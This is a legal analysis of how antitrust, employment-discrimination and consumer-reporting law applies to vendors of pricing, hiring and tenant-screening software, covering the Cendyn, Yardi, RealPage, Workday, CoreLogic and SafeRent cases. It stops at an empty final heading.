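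Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), another law firm's analysis, finds the decisions largely reconcilable. The Las Vegas guests had dropped the claim that the hotels agreed with one another, and they had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. The Atlantic City guests alleged both. Holland & Knight (2026) sees a similar consensus emerging, under which a claim of an agreement between competitors may survive a motion to dismiss if plaintiffs allege that the competitors contributed confidential data and the vendor pooled it to recommend prices, and otherwise fails.

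Arnold & Porter also lists the hotels' adherence to the recommendations as a difference between the cases, but this is less convincing because the Las Vegas guests had also alleged that hotels accepted 90% of recommendations and that overrides required special permission. The Atlantic City complaint added only the scoring and the instruction to override rarely.

The data allegations may also have been closer than they seem. The American Antitrust Institute, which supported the Las Vegas guests, described them in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025) as alleging that the algorithm used the hotels' non-public information to make recommendations. If that meant the algorithm pooled the hotels' information, the Ninth Circuit misread the complaint and the two courts reached opposite results on much the same facts. But the description also fits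 software that uses each hotel's figures only for that hotel, which is how Bea understood it.

Arnold & Porter has the stronger argument about the rule. Bea wrote that hotels which agreed among themselves to follow Cendyn's prices would "undoubtedly" break the law, and McKee needed an agreement among the hotels to reinstate the claim. The courts differ more in how readily they become suspicious when competitors take the same pricing advice. That difference could become a real conflict in a case unlike the two appeals, such as one in which a vendor pools confidential data but nothing else suggests that its clients had an understanding. Trial courts have not settled on an approach. Arnold & Porter contrasts *Segal v. Amadeus*, in which a federal court in Illinois dismissed claims involving the travel-technology company Amadeus on March 31, 2026, with the rulings that let the RealPage class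 action and a suit against Yardi proceed.

Cendyn sold the same family of products in both cities, and the Atlantic City guests must now find evidence that Cendyn pooled the data. Plaintiffs in a case against Yardi, a competitor of RealPage, reached the stage where they had to produce such evidence, and they lost.

### Yardi: what the source code proved

In February 2024, two renters, Victor Mach and Chelsea Stephney, sued Yardi and several property managers in Alameda County, California, under the Cartwright Act, the state's antitrust statute. The Act is stricter than federal law in one respect, because it prohibits vertical price-fixing, such as a manufacturer's control of its retailers' prices, regardless of any benefits. The renters alleged a "give to get" deal in which property managers gave Yardi their confidential rents, knowing that the software would use them to calculate rents for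 competitors, and in return received recommendations based on their competitors' rents.

Judge Michael Markman refused to dismiss the complaint. The parties then agreed to begin with one factual question, whether Yardi's software used one client's data to make recommendations to another, and Yardi handed the renters its source code. Markman's summary judgment order, dated October 6, 2025, describes what the evidence showed about the product, Revenue IQ, formerly called RENTmaximizer:

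- Landlords enter their own rents, but the code cannot use those figures to recommend rents to other clients.
- To compare a building with its competitors, the client typically chooses three to five properties for each type of unit. The rents of those properties come from Yardi's databases. To gather some of them, Yardi's agents telephone landlords and pretend to be looking for a flat.
- An optional rule forecasts how many units will be vacant in 30 days, using nationwide trends to weight the landlord's own data.

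The telephone calls helped Yardi's defence. Markman accepted that rents gathered this way could be commercially sensitive even though any caller could learn them. But a landlord whom Yardi tricks into disclosing a rent has not agreed to share it, and Markman called the practice "the exact opposite" of the scheme alleged in the complaint.

The renters then changed their argument, saying that the source of the data did not matter because Yardi had invited landlords to adopt a common algorithm to beat the market, and the landlords had accepted. Markman found no evidence of any understanding among the landlords and held that using the same software is not itself a violation. He relied on *Gibson*, which did not bind him on California law but was persuasive to him. He also remarked that this theory would probably fall under the rule of reason, though his decision did not depend on that point.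 The renters would then have had to prove market power across the whole California rental market, which he thought would be exceptionally difficult. He granted summary judgment to Yardi and the two property managers who had joined its motion.

The source code mattered because plaintiffs in these cases usually ask the court to infer an agreement from the exchange of data. A landlord takes a risk in giving its confidential rents to a system that advises competitors, and the risk makes most sense if the competitors do the same and nobody uses the information to undercut the rest. If the software uses each landlord's figures only for that landlord, the court has no such bargain to infer, and only licences like those the Ninth Circuit found harmless remain. A vendor that can prove its software works this way may therefore defeat a hub-and-spoke claim without a trial or an inquiry into rents, even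 though the software advised every defendant.

Code proves less in other kinds of case. It cannot show whether competitors agreed outside the software to follow its recommendations. It also does not answer the objection that a common formula can raise prices using public data alone. If a vendor trains a model on its clients' records, what the model learned is stored in its parameters, and the code that runs it may look harmless. An expert would need the training records as well.

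Yardi is still defending *Duffy v. Yardi* in federal court in Seattle. The renters alleged that landlords had agreed among themselves to give Yardi their rental information, use its software and implement its recommendations. According to Markman, the court relied on *Interstate Circuit*, the 1939 cinema case, and held in 2024 that landlords can act together by accepting an invitation to join a common scheme. Arnold & Porter says the court allowed a claim under the per se rule.

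Markman had let the California case proceed on similar grounds, but the renters there later failed to produce the evidence. His decision does not bind the Seattle court, which is applying federal law to a different group of plaintiffs, but Yardi can offer the same code as evidence there. Although *Gibson* does bind that court, it does not end the case, because the Seattle renters allege an agreement among the landlords, the claim the Las Vegas guests gave up.

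### Laws that regulate the tool

Legislatures can make these disputes easier for plaintiffs by regulating the software itself. California did so cautiously in AB 325, signed in October 2025 and effective January 1, 2026. The law added section 16729 to the Cartwright Act, in the state's Business and Professions Code. The section covers any "common pricing algorithm", defined as a methodology used by two or more persons that draws on competitor data to "recommend, align, stabilize, set, or otherwise influence a price or commercial term". The data need not be confidential.

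The section makes it unlawful to "use or distribute" such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or if the person using or distributing it "coerces" someone else to adopt the price or term the algorithm recommends. The word "distribute" covers the vendor's part in the violation, so plaintiffs no longer have to explain how a company that is not a landlord can break a law about rents. The coercion rule is the larger change, because it does not require an agreement between competitors. The statute does not define coercion, so courts will have to decide whether it includes pressure such as Cendyn's alleged scoring of hotels that override its prices.

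AB 325 also reduced what a complaint under the Cartwright Act must allege. Plaintiffs need only make a conspiracy plausible, without alleging facts that tend to rule out independent action. This would not have saved the renters in *Mach*, because they lost at summary judgment, where California courts still require evidence that tends to exclude independent action.

New York went further for residential rentals. Section 340-b of its General Business Law makes it unlawful for landlords to adjust rents or renewal terms "based on recommendations from a software, data analytics services, or algorithmic device" (quoted in Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing*, 2026). The ban applies if the software performs a "coordinating function". It does so if it collects rents or similar figures from two or more landlords, processes them, and recommends "rental prices, lease renewal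 terms, ideal occupancy levels or other lease terms", as Newsday quotes the law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on October 16, 2025, and it took effect in December, making New York the first state with such a ban, according to the trade publication Multifamily Dive (2026).

A companion clause covers vendors that operate or license such software to facilitate an agreement between landlords not to compete. Unlike the RealPage decree, the law does not exempt old or public data, so a landlord can break it by using a product the Justice Department has accepted.

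RealPage sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James, in federal court in Manhattan in November 2025. RealPage's *Memorandum of Law in Support* (2025) argued that a recommended rent is a form of advice, so the law restricts speech in violation of the First Amendment. RealPage wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, a constitutional test that few laws survive. James replied that the law regulates anticompetitive conduct, not protected speech, according to MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026).

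On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni took a position between the two, holding that the software's recommendations are commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less strongly than political speech (Devlin 2026, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*). A law restricting such speech must pass intermediate scrutiny, which requires a reasonable fit between the law and its purpose. Caproni thought RealPage was likely to show that the ban on landlords' use of the recommendations fails that test, and she blocked that provision while the case continues. She called the decision a "close call", and Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that she found RealPage only "marginally" likely to win.

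The ruling is preliminary. James has asked Caproni to reconsider it and lift the injunction (Law360, *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*), and RealPage has urged her to keep the injunction in place (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

If Caproni's reasoning holds, a law that forbids a client to act on a vendor's recommendation will need a constitutional justification, even if the vendor remains free to make the recommendation. New York's ban is vulnerable to a constitutional challenge because it does not require proof that the landlords agreed on anything, which would also make the ban easy to enforce. California's statute is probably safer because it punishes conspiracy or coercion, but not a recommendation alone.

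## The vendor as the client's agent: Workday and hiring software

California and New York passed new statutes to regulate pricing software directly, but the main federal laws against job discrimination already reach beyond the company that does the hiring. The definition of "employer" includes "any agent" of an employer in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race and sex among other grounds, in the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which protects people aged 40 and over, and in the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, whose software collects and screens job applications for other companies, now depends on the phrase "any agent". He filed it in federal court in California in February 2023 and did not sue any of the employers that had turned him down. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate.

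### What makes a company an agent

"Any agent" may mean only that an employer is liable for what its agents do, which is how Workday read it. Or it may make the agent legally an employer, so that a rejected applicant can sue the agent itself.

Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay in the *Stanford Law Review Online*, divides the common-law definition of an agent in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* into four elements: the principal's consent, action on the principal's behalf, the principal's control, and the agent's consent, which the agent can give by doing the work. In Chang's view, when an employer signs a contract with Workday and uploads its vacancies, the arrangement clearly meets every element except control.

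Judges in discrimination cases had often asked a looser question, whether the employer had handed over a job that employers normally do themselves. In 1982 the federal appeals court in New York held that a company administering retirement benefits was liable under Title VII as an employer's agent. The company had calculated the benefits from mortality tables that gave men higher payments. The court looked at what the employer had delegated and did not discuss how the administrator did the work.

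### The two rulings of 2024

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday and been rejected every time. His first complaint called Workday an "employment agency", another kind of business that the statutes cover. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in January 2024 because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday procured workers for employers, according to the law firm Duane Morris's *California Court Dismisses Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* (2024). He had also failed to say whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mixture, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024). Lin let him file a new complaint arguing that Workday was the employers'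 agent.

In his new complaint, he said that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He also said that Hewlett Packard, where he was working on contract, had rejected him for a job whose requirements matched the work he was already doing.

In July 2024 Lin allowed the main federal claims to proceed (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). She held that the plain wording of the statutes forbids an employer's agent to discriminate, and that an outside company can be such an agent if the employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated to it the tasks of rejecting applicants and choosing whom to advance.

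Workday relied on a 1993 Ninth Circuit decision that individual supervisors are not liable as agents. It raised the argument only at the hearing, so Lin treated it as waived, but she also rejected it. The Ninth Circuit had wanted to protect people of limited means and had assumed that an employer would keep its own staff from discriminating. Lin found that neither reason applied to a software company outside the employer's tight control. At the hearing, she had asked about a vendor that secretly built a tool to screen out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer unaware of the screening could not be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed to Lin that nobody would be liable for it without agency liability.

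Judge Lin did not treat every software company as an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Neither does the provider of the e-mail service that carries the rejections. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, rejected some candidates and recommended others. Lin saw no reason to treat such software differently from a human contractor, since that would let employers escape the law by replacing the contractor with a program.

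Several of Mobley's claims failed. Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the vacancies himself. His claim of intentional discrimination failed because he alleged at most that Workday knew its tools had unequal effects, and knowledge alone is not intent. His claim that Workday had aided discrimination under California law failed because he had not said which employers discriminated or how Workday knew about it. Plaintiffs therefore want to argue that a vendor is the employer's agent, since an agent can be liable for the disparate impact of its own software, whereas an aiding claim requires proof that another company broke the law and that the vendor knew.

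Lin inferred the unequal effect from Mobley's record of rejections across many industries, with Workday as the common factor. This was enough for a complaint, but it is weak evidence, because Workday also runs the web pages where people apply, and a rejection on its platform does not show that its AI scored anyone.

### The age collective and the 1.1 billion applications

Four more people over 40 gave similar accounts of hundreds of failed applications. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the age claim go forward as a preliminary collective action, which at this stage serves to notify people. It covers applicants aged 40 and over who have used Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". Lin defined the phrase in three parts:

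- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was something other than a recommendation to hire.
- Either the employer received that result or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday objected that it does not recommend anybody. Judge Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. An applicant rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if someone at the employer then rejected them. She left the parties to work out whether any rating below "strong" should count. She excluded applicants whom the software had screened only on criteria the employer chose, because for them Workday was no different from a spreadsheet.

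Workday warned the court that 1.1 billion applications "were rejected using Workday" in the period, so notice could go to hundreds of millions of people. Chang describes the order as aggregating about 1.1 billion "processed" applications, but Workday's figure covers only rejected ones. It also counts applications rather than people, regardless of the applicant's age or whether the employer had switched on any AI feature. Lin called it a rough estimate that ignored the limits she had set. More than 15,000 people have joined the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a blog post that quotes the court filings.

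On July 29, 2025, Lin extended the collective to applicants whom HiredScore's features had scored or ranked. Workday had bought HiredScore in 2024, after Mobley sued. Its Spotlight feature measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants for new openings. Workday said that HiredScore was a separate product built on separate technology. According to Chang, Lin rejected that argument and postponed the question of whether the scoring algorithms differed too much. Workday could exclude a customer's applicants only by showing that its AI had sent that customer no scores or rankings, or that the customer had not relied on the AI features to score or screen anyone. A vendor that buys a screening product may therefore bring that product's users into a lawsuit already under way. In December 2025, the court approved a plan for notifying applicants, according to the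 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

### Whether a client controls an algorithm it cannot inspect

An employer that licenses Workday's software cannot see how it scores people or supervise it as it works, so if agency requires control, Workday looks like an independent supplier. Lin did not resolve this difficulty in 2024. She asked what the employers had delegated and did not go through the *Restatement*'s elements. She even counted the employers' lack of tight control in favour of holding Workday liable.

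Chang thinks a court must address the common-law elements of agency, because the Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992) that undefined common-law terms in a statute keep their common-law meaning. He argues that the right to control counts even if the principal seldom uses it. Under the *Restatement*, a person can be an agent even if the principal has no right to direct the agent's professional judgment. An employer that uses Workday can end the contract, switch features off or reconfigure them, audit the results and override individual ones. Chang argues that these powers give the employer enough control, and that it delegates only the moment-to-moment screening.

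This shows that the vendor of a closed algorithm can be an agent, but it does not distinguish agents from ordinary suppliers. Anyone who licenses a spreadsheet program can also stop paying for it, change its settings and ignore its output. The difference in Workday's case has to come from the delegation of a hiring decision, which is where Lin looked for it. The comparison with professional judgment is also loose, because a client can tell a lawyer to drop a claim halfway through a case, while an employer may have no way to make a scoring model give less weight to a gap in employment. The power to audit is also limited by the contract and the vendor's records.

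Workday's defence supports Chang on this point. The company says that its customers can enable, disable, use or ignore its AI features, which comes close to describing control by the customers. The same facts make it harder to argue that the customers delegated the decision. When the software takes over more of the decision, plaintiffs can prove delegation more easily but have more difficulty proving control.

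### Tools that only rank

Chang distinguishes agents from suppliers by "decisional weight". A vendor that supplies a database of candidates without scoring them has none, while one whose software rejects people before anyone at the employer opens the file has all of it. When recruiters review the software's recommendations, the vendor is an agent if they almost always follow them, but not if they treat them as one consideration among several.

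Suppose 400 people apply for a job, the software ranks them, and a recruiter reads only the top 30 files. The software has rejected nobody, yet the applicant in 200th place had no chance. By Chang's test the vendor is an agent, because the ranking determined whose files the recruiter would read. If a recruiter at another company reads all 400 files, the vendor is not an agent there, even though the software and its settings are the same. The vendor's liability would then depend on recruiters' habits, which it does not control and may not know about. Chang suggests that plaintiffs could begin with the vendor's advertising, such as claims about how much screening time the product saves, or with statistics showing that no one below a certain score gets an interview. Employers usually hold those statistics.

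Lin used a broader test for who could join the collective. It is enough that a low score reached the employer, however much weight the employer gave it, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. But she did not hold that Workday was the agent of an employer who ignored its scores. Chang also relies on Supreme Court decisions that a human's final say does not excuse a biased step earlier in the process. Those decisions help show that a biased ranking can cause discrimination, but because the defendants were employers, they do not establish that the supplier of a ranking is an agent.

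Fetch is a harder case than ranking because the people it passes over may never hear about the vacancy. It also comes closer to what an employment agency does, which is find workers for employers. But Lin had permanently dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency a year before HiredScore entered the case.

By the same test, Chang would exclude both OpenAI in the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI* and the publisher of a model that employers download and run themselves. Applicants avoided the agency question by suing Eightfold, another company that recommends candidates, under consumer-reporting law.

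### California's more direct route

California's Fair Employment and Housing Act also counts an employer's agent as an employer. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that the agent itself can be held directly liable if it has at least five employees and acts for an employer in activities that the Act regulates. Kristina Raines had a job offer that depended on a medical screening. The clinic that did the screening asked for the date of her last menstrual period, and the employer withdrew the offer after she refused to answer. The court left open how much the employer's control over the agent matters.

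Mobley and three other named plaintiffs later added claims under the Act. Lin sent those claims back in March 2026 because the plaintiffs had not connected them to California. They responded that Workday designs, maintains and controls the tools at its headquarters there, according to HR Dive (2026). On June 22 she let the claims proceed. Workday had argued that its liability as an agent must depend on its customers' liability. Lin relied on *Raines* to hold that Workday would answer for its own conduct, according to the Duane Morris lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

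She also held that applying the Act to work done in California did not extend state law outside the state, wherever the applicants lived. At the hearing she had called Workday's contrary position "odd", because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every state and country where people apply (Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). A vendor based in California may therefore face claims under California law from applicants elsewhere. Workday says the claims are false, that its technology looks only at job qualifications, and that its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else" (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)).

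California's Civil Rights Council has also amended its employment regulations to cover software, effective October 1, 2025. The regulations, as quoted by Chang, define an agent as anyone who acts for an employer "to exercise a function traditionally exercised by the employer", even if an automated system does the work "in whole or in part". A system counts as automated decision-making even if it only helps a person decide, so a tool that ranks applicants can qualify. Employers must keep the system's data for four years. Evidence of testing for bias, or its absence, is relevant to a claim or a defence.

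The agreement between Lin, the Council and the plaintiffs' lawyers is weaker evidence for the theory than Chang claims. He considers it strong because three independent drafters reached it, but he also notes that the Council finished its rules after Lin's 2024 order and followed her wording closely, and that the plaintiffs then adopted the same principle in their complaint.

### The evidence that suing the vendor does not produce

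To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to know how applicants of different ages and races fared. Workday stores that information, but it belongs to the employers, and none of them is a defendant. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to hand it over, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday's contracts allow it to release customers' data under a court order, but Beeler held that this did not give Workday a legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some of the employers the plaintiffs approached had told them to ask Workday.

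Lin sent back one question, whether Workday nonetheless possessed the data because they sit on its servers. In July the court decided that it did not, according to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026), an article for a New Zealand consultancy. Customers keep the data in separate, password-protected accounts, and their contracts forbid Workday to enter those accounts freely.

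Beeler also denied the plaintiffs access to Workday's own tests of its software for bias. Attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned the testing in a published fact sheet, but Beeler held that mentioning it outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. Workday can therefore tell the public that it tests its tools rigorously without showing the plaintiffs the results. If it relied on those results in court, the plaintiffs would have a stronger argument for disclosure.

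Beeler did order Workday to produce the workforce reports it prepares for the government. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so the reports bear on what it knew about demographic disparities.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, supported Mobley in April 2024 with a brief arguing that he had plausibly described Workday as an agent. In January 2025 it removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. In April 2025 Executive Order 14281 declared a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability and directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The EEOC had never brought a case of its own over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Private plaintiffs can no longer count on the agency's support in court, and they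 have less reason to expect the government to bring cases itself.

The order does not stop private suits, as the law firm PintoBrown explained in *Federal Court Grants Class Certification in Workday AI Case* (2025). Title VII contains an express disparate-impact provision, which only Congress can repeal.

Workday has also tried to use *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Chang replies that the agency theory never relied on the EEOC's view. That is true of Lin's 2024 order, which rests on the statutes' wording and earlier cases. The age claim is more vulnerable to this argument. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that the ADEA lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin followed a 2017 decision of her own court that applicants can sue, which Workday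 argued had depended on deference to the EEOC. She disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday take the question to the Ninth Circuit early (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). If the Ninth Circuit eventually sides with Workday, the federal age collective will fail even if Workday is an agent, but the race claim under Title VII would survive.

### The class hearing in March 2027

The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny quotes Workday as telling her that the classes would "sweep in millions of applicants" to hundreds of employers over six years. Workday says that two companies built Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches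 them on and configures them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the collective.

Lin put off some of these arguments in 2025 because the evidence was incomplete. She must now decide whether one common practice connects the applicants, and whether their lawyers can handle a class of this size. In January 2026, two days before the original deadline for the class motion, the judge said the evidence indicated that the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" (Law360). They blamed Workday for producing documents late. The court will hear the motion on March 9, 2027, according to Strydom. If Lin denies it and breaks up the collective, applicants can still sue Workday as an agent, but each will have to prove a statistical disparity with records held by employers who are not in the case.

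## The vendor as a seller of reports on people: tenant and job-applicant scores

The applicants suing Workday have to prove that it acted as the employers' agent, and the statistics they need belong to employers who are not in the case. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law of 1970, avoids both difficulties. It gives companies that sell information about people their own duties towards those people, whatever the client does with the information.

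### Who counts as a consumer reporting agency

The Act applies to any "consumer reporting agency". A company becomes one, without registering, if it regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers, normally for a fee, to supply consumer reports to third parties. A consumer report is a communication about someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of living. It must also be used, or be meant to be used, as a factor in deciding whether that person gets credit, insurance, a job or, among other things, a tenancy. The agency need not make or recommend the decision. A company that sells landlords a list of an applicant's past eviction suits is covered even if it offers no opinion on them.

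An agency has four main duties:

- It must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, and it generally may not report arrests, eviction suits or other adverse items more than seven years old, apart from convictions.
- It must show people the information it holds on them if they ask and prove their identity.
- It must investigate when someone disputes an entry, and correct or delete whatever it cannot verify.
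- It may supply a report for hiring only if the employer certifies that it has told the applicant and obtained written permission.

A person can sue a careless agency for actual losses. If the breach was wilful, the person can instead claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The total can be large in a class action.

In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies that enforce the Act, announced a case against AppFolio, which sells property-management software and background reports on tenants. The commission alleged that AppFolio bought criminal and eviction records from another company and passed them to landlords without reasonable checks, so that some reports contained a stranger's record or the wrong outcome of a case. It also alleged that AppFolio reported evictions and arrests that were more than seven years old.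 AppFolio settled, agreeing to pay a $4.25 million civil penalty and change its procedures, so no court tested the allegations. The commission did not have to show that any landlord had broken the law, and it treated AppFolio as responsible for checking records that another company had collected.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act does little for an applicant whose report is accurate. A landlord may reject someone over a true record, and if such refusals fall more heavily on one race, the applicant must rely on the Fair Housing Act. A plaintiff claiming disparate impact must show that a practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect. The defendant can answer that the practice is necessary for a legitimate purpose, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose. Vendors have mostly contested causation, because the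 landlord is the one who refuses the tenant.

### CoreLogic: the landlord's rules in the vendor's software

In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked WinnResidential, which managed her building in Connecticut, to let her son Mikhail move in with her. An accident the year before had left him unable to walk or speak. WinnResidential refused because a report from CoreLogic showed a criminal record. The record was a Pennsylvania shoplifting charge from before the accident that had not led to a conviction. Arroyo learned in April 2017 that the charge had been withdrawn, and WinnResidential let Mikhail move in that June, ten days after a state agency held a hearing on her complaint.

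The report came from a CoreLogic product called CrimSAFE. It searches records from more than 800 jurisdictions, and CoreLogic sorts these records into 36 kinds of offence. For each kind, the landlord enters how many years back to search, up to seven for charges and 99 for convictions. CrimSAFE flagged 6% of applicants, while an unfiltered CoreLogic product flagged 14% of the same group.

Judge Vanessa Bryant of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut rejected the housing claim after a ten-day trial, in her *Memorandum of Decision and Order* (2023). She found that the landlord controlled the process by deciding who on its staff saw the full records, which records mattered, how staff reviewed them and whether to accept the applicant. WinnResidential had hidden the details from its leasing staff, so the person dealing with Arroyo saw only that the search had found a record.

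Other evidence suggested that CoreLogic played a part in rejecting applicants. In a 2015 sales document, CoreLogic promised landlords an "accept/decline leasing decision", and older forms and training slides referred to declining applicants. When landlords asked for advice on settings, CoreLogic's account managers told them what other customers had chosen. One WinnResidential employee testified that he thought CrimSAFE made the decision, but Bryant did not believe him, partly because he remembered so little. She gave more weight to newer materials, to training that instructed landlords to apply their own policies, and to the contract, which made the landlord solely responsible for obeying the law. She also noted that the credit section of the same report used the word "decline", while the criminal section showed only "Record(s) Found" and an instruction for staff to check whether the records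 applied.

Arroyo appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), decided on February 20, Judge Steven Menashi upheld the result but corrected the reasoning. Bryant had first asked whether the Fair Housing Act applied to CoreLogic at all. Menashi held that the Act excludes no class of defendant, so a screening company can be liable if it caused the denial of housing. But it must have caused the denial directly. Under Supreme Court precedent, a defendant is liable only for harm that occurs at the first step after its conduct, even if it could foresee later harm. CoreLogic supplied a tool, and WinnResidential then chose the settings, selected the relevant records and decided on the application.

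Arroyo argued that CoreLogic could have prevented the refusal by leaving out old records and charges that never led to a conviction. Menashi replied that the Fair Credit Reporting Act allows an agency to report such charges for seven years, and that supplying lawful information does not separately violate the housing law. The Act therefore helped to protect the vendor as well as imposing duties on it.

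The argument about old records and unproven charges had some force. Carroll (2024) pointed out in *Artificial Intolerance* that federal housing officials had warned landlords in 2016 against refusing tenants over arrests without convictions. CoreLogic knew about this guidance, passed it on to clients and acknowledged that it might have to rework its algorithms. Carroll concluded that the Fair Housing Act should cover screening companies. The appeals court has since agreed in principle, but under the direct-cause rule a vendor is not liable just because it knows how clients are likely to use its product.

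Arroyo also relied on the "cat's paw" theory from employment law, under which a biased supervisor's report can make an employer liable even if someone else did the firing. Menashi held that the theory applies only when the decision-maker is a mere conduit for another's policy. WinnResidential was applying its own screening policies, which "did not originate with CoreLogic".

The Second Circuit treated causation as a question of fact and reviewed Bryant's finding only for clear error. So a judge who heard evidence that a landlord automatically followed a vendor's recommendation could reach the opposite finding without contradicting the appeals court's decision.

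### Arroyo's claim to see the report

Arroyo won only one claim at trial, and she lost it on appeal. In 2016, as Mikhail's court-appointed conservator, she had asked CoreLogic for his file. CoreLogic demanded a power of attorney from him, which he was legally incapable of giving. Bryant held that this demand wilfully violated the Fair Credit Reporting Act for about four months and awarded $1,000 in statutory damages plus treble punitive damages.

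The Second Circuit reversed that award. The right to see a file depends on proper identification, and Arroyo's copy of the conservatorship certificate did not show the seal that made it valid. In November 2016 CoreLogic told her that a copy with a visible seal would be enough, but she never sent one. The court concluded that the impossible demand was not the reason she didn't get the file. CoreLogic had a duty to disclose the file regardless of what WinnResidential did, but that duty depended on paperwork that a family under strain found hard to produce.

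The appeals court also dismissed the housing claim of the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, the nonprofit that had sued with Arroyo. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, an organisation does not suffer a legal injury merely by spending money to oppose a defendant's practices. Such groups often have the expertise and funds to challenge a vendor, but to sue in this circuit they will now need an injured applicant or proof that the vendor disrupted their own services.

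### SafeRent: the vendor's own formula

Mary Louis sued the same company, by then renamed SafeRent, in Massachusetts. Judge Kelley let the housing claims proceed, ruling on the complaint alone. The plaintiffs had no figures on how many Black, Hispanic and white applicants SafeRent's clients had rejected, so they relied on national median credit scores, which in October 2021 were 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. SafeRent replied that credit history was only one input to its score. Kelley thought it reasonable to infer a disparity, because most of the other inputs, such as bankruptcies and overdue accounts, also reflected a person's finances. She added that SafeRent had not created the inequality in credit scores but had chosen to rely on it.

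The client set the contested rule in CrimSAFE, and the vendor set it in the SafeRent Score. WinnResidential chose to count a theft charge of a certain age against applicants, which excluded Mikhail Arroyo. SafeRent decided that debts unrelated to rent would lower the score and that a housing voucher would not raise it. The plaintiffs said this rule was discriminatory, and according to the complaint, landlords could not change it. Landlords could adjust only the cut-off. Lowering it would let them accept more people, but a voucher holder with old debts would still rank below an applicant without them.

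The difference is one of degree, and the plaintiffs might have had trouble at trial. Massachusetts is outside the Second Circuit, but a court there could have adopted the same first-step test, and SafeRent would have argued that the landlord's choice of cut-off came between the score and the refusal. Monica Douglas's successful appeal would have helped SafeRent, because it showed that a landlord could reverse its decision. Douglas, the other named applicant, had appealed with the help of a housing group. Louis had better evidence, since her landlord told her it could not override the result. Under Menashi's reasoning, she could have argued that her landlord was the conduit for a policy that originated with SafeRent.

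The contrast between the cases gives vendors a reason to offer settings and add a sentence telling clients to make their own decisions. These changes may do little for applicants. WinnResidential's leasing agent ignored CrimSAFE's instruction to check the records and told Arroyo that the answer was no. When Arroyo complained to the state, WinnResidential said it did not know the facts behind the criminal findings because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. Yet CoreLogic successfully argued that the landlord was in charge.

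### What SafeRent paid and changed

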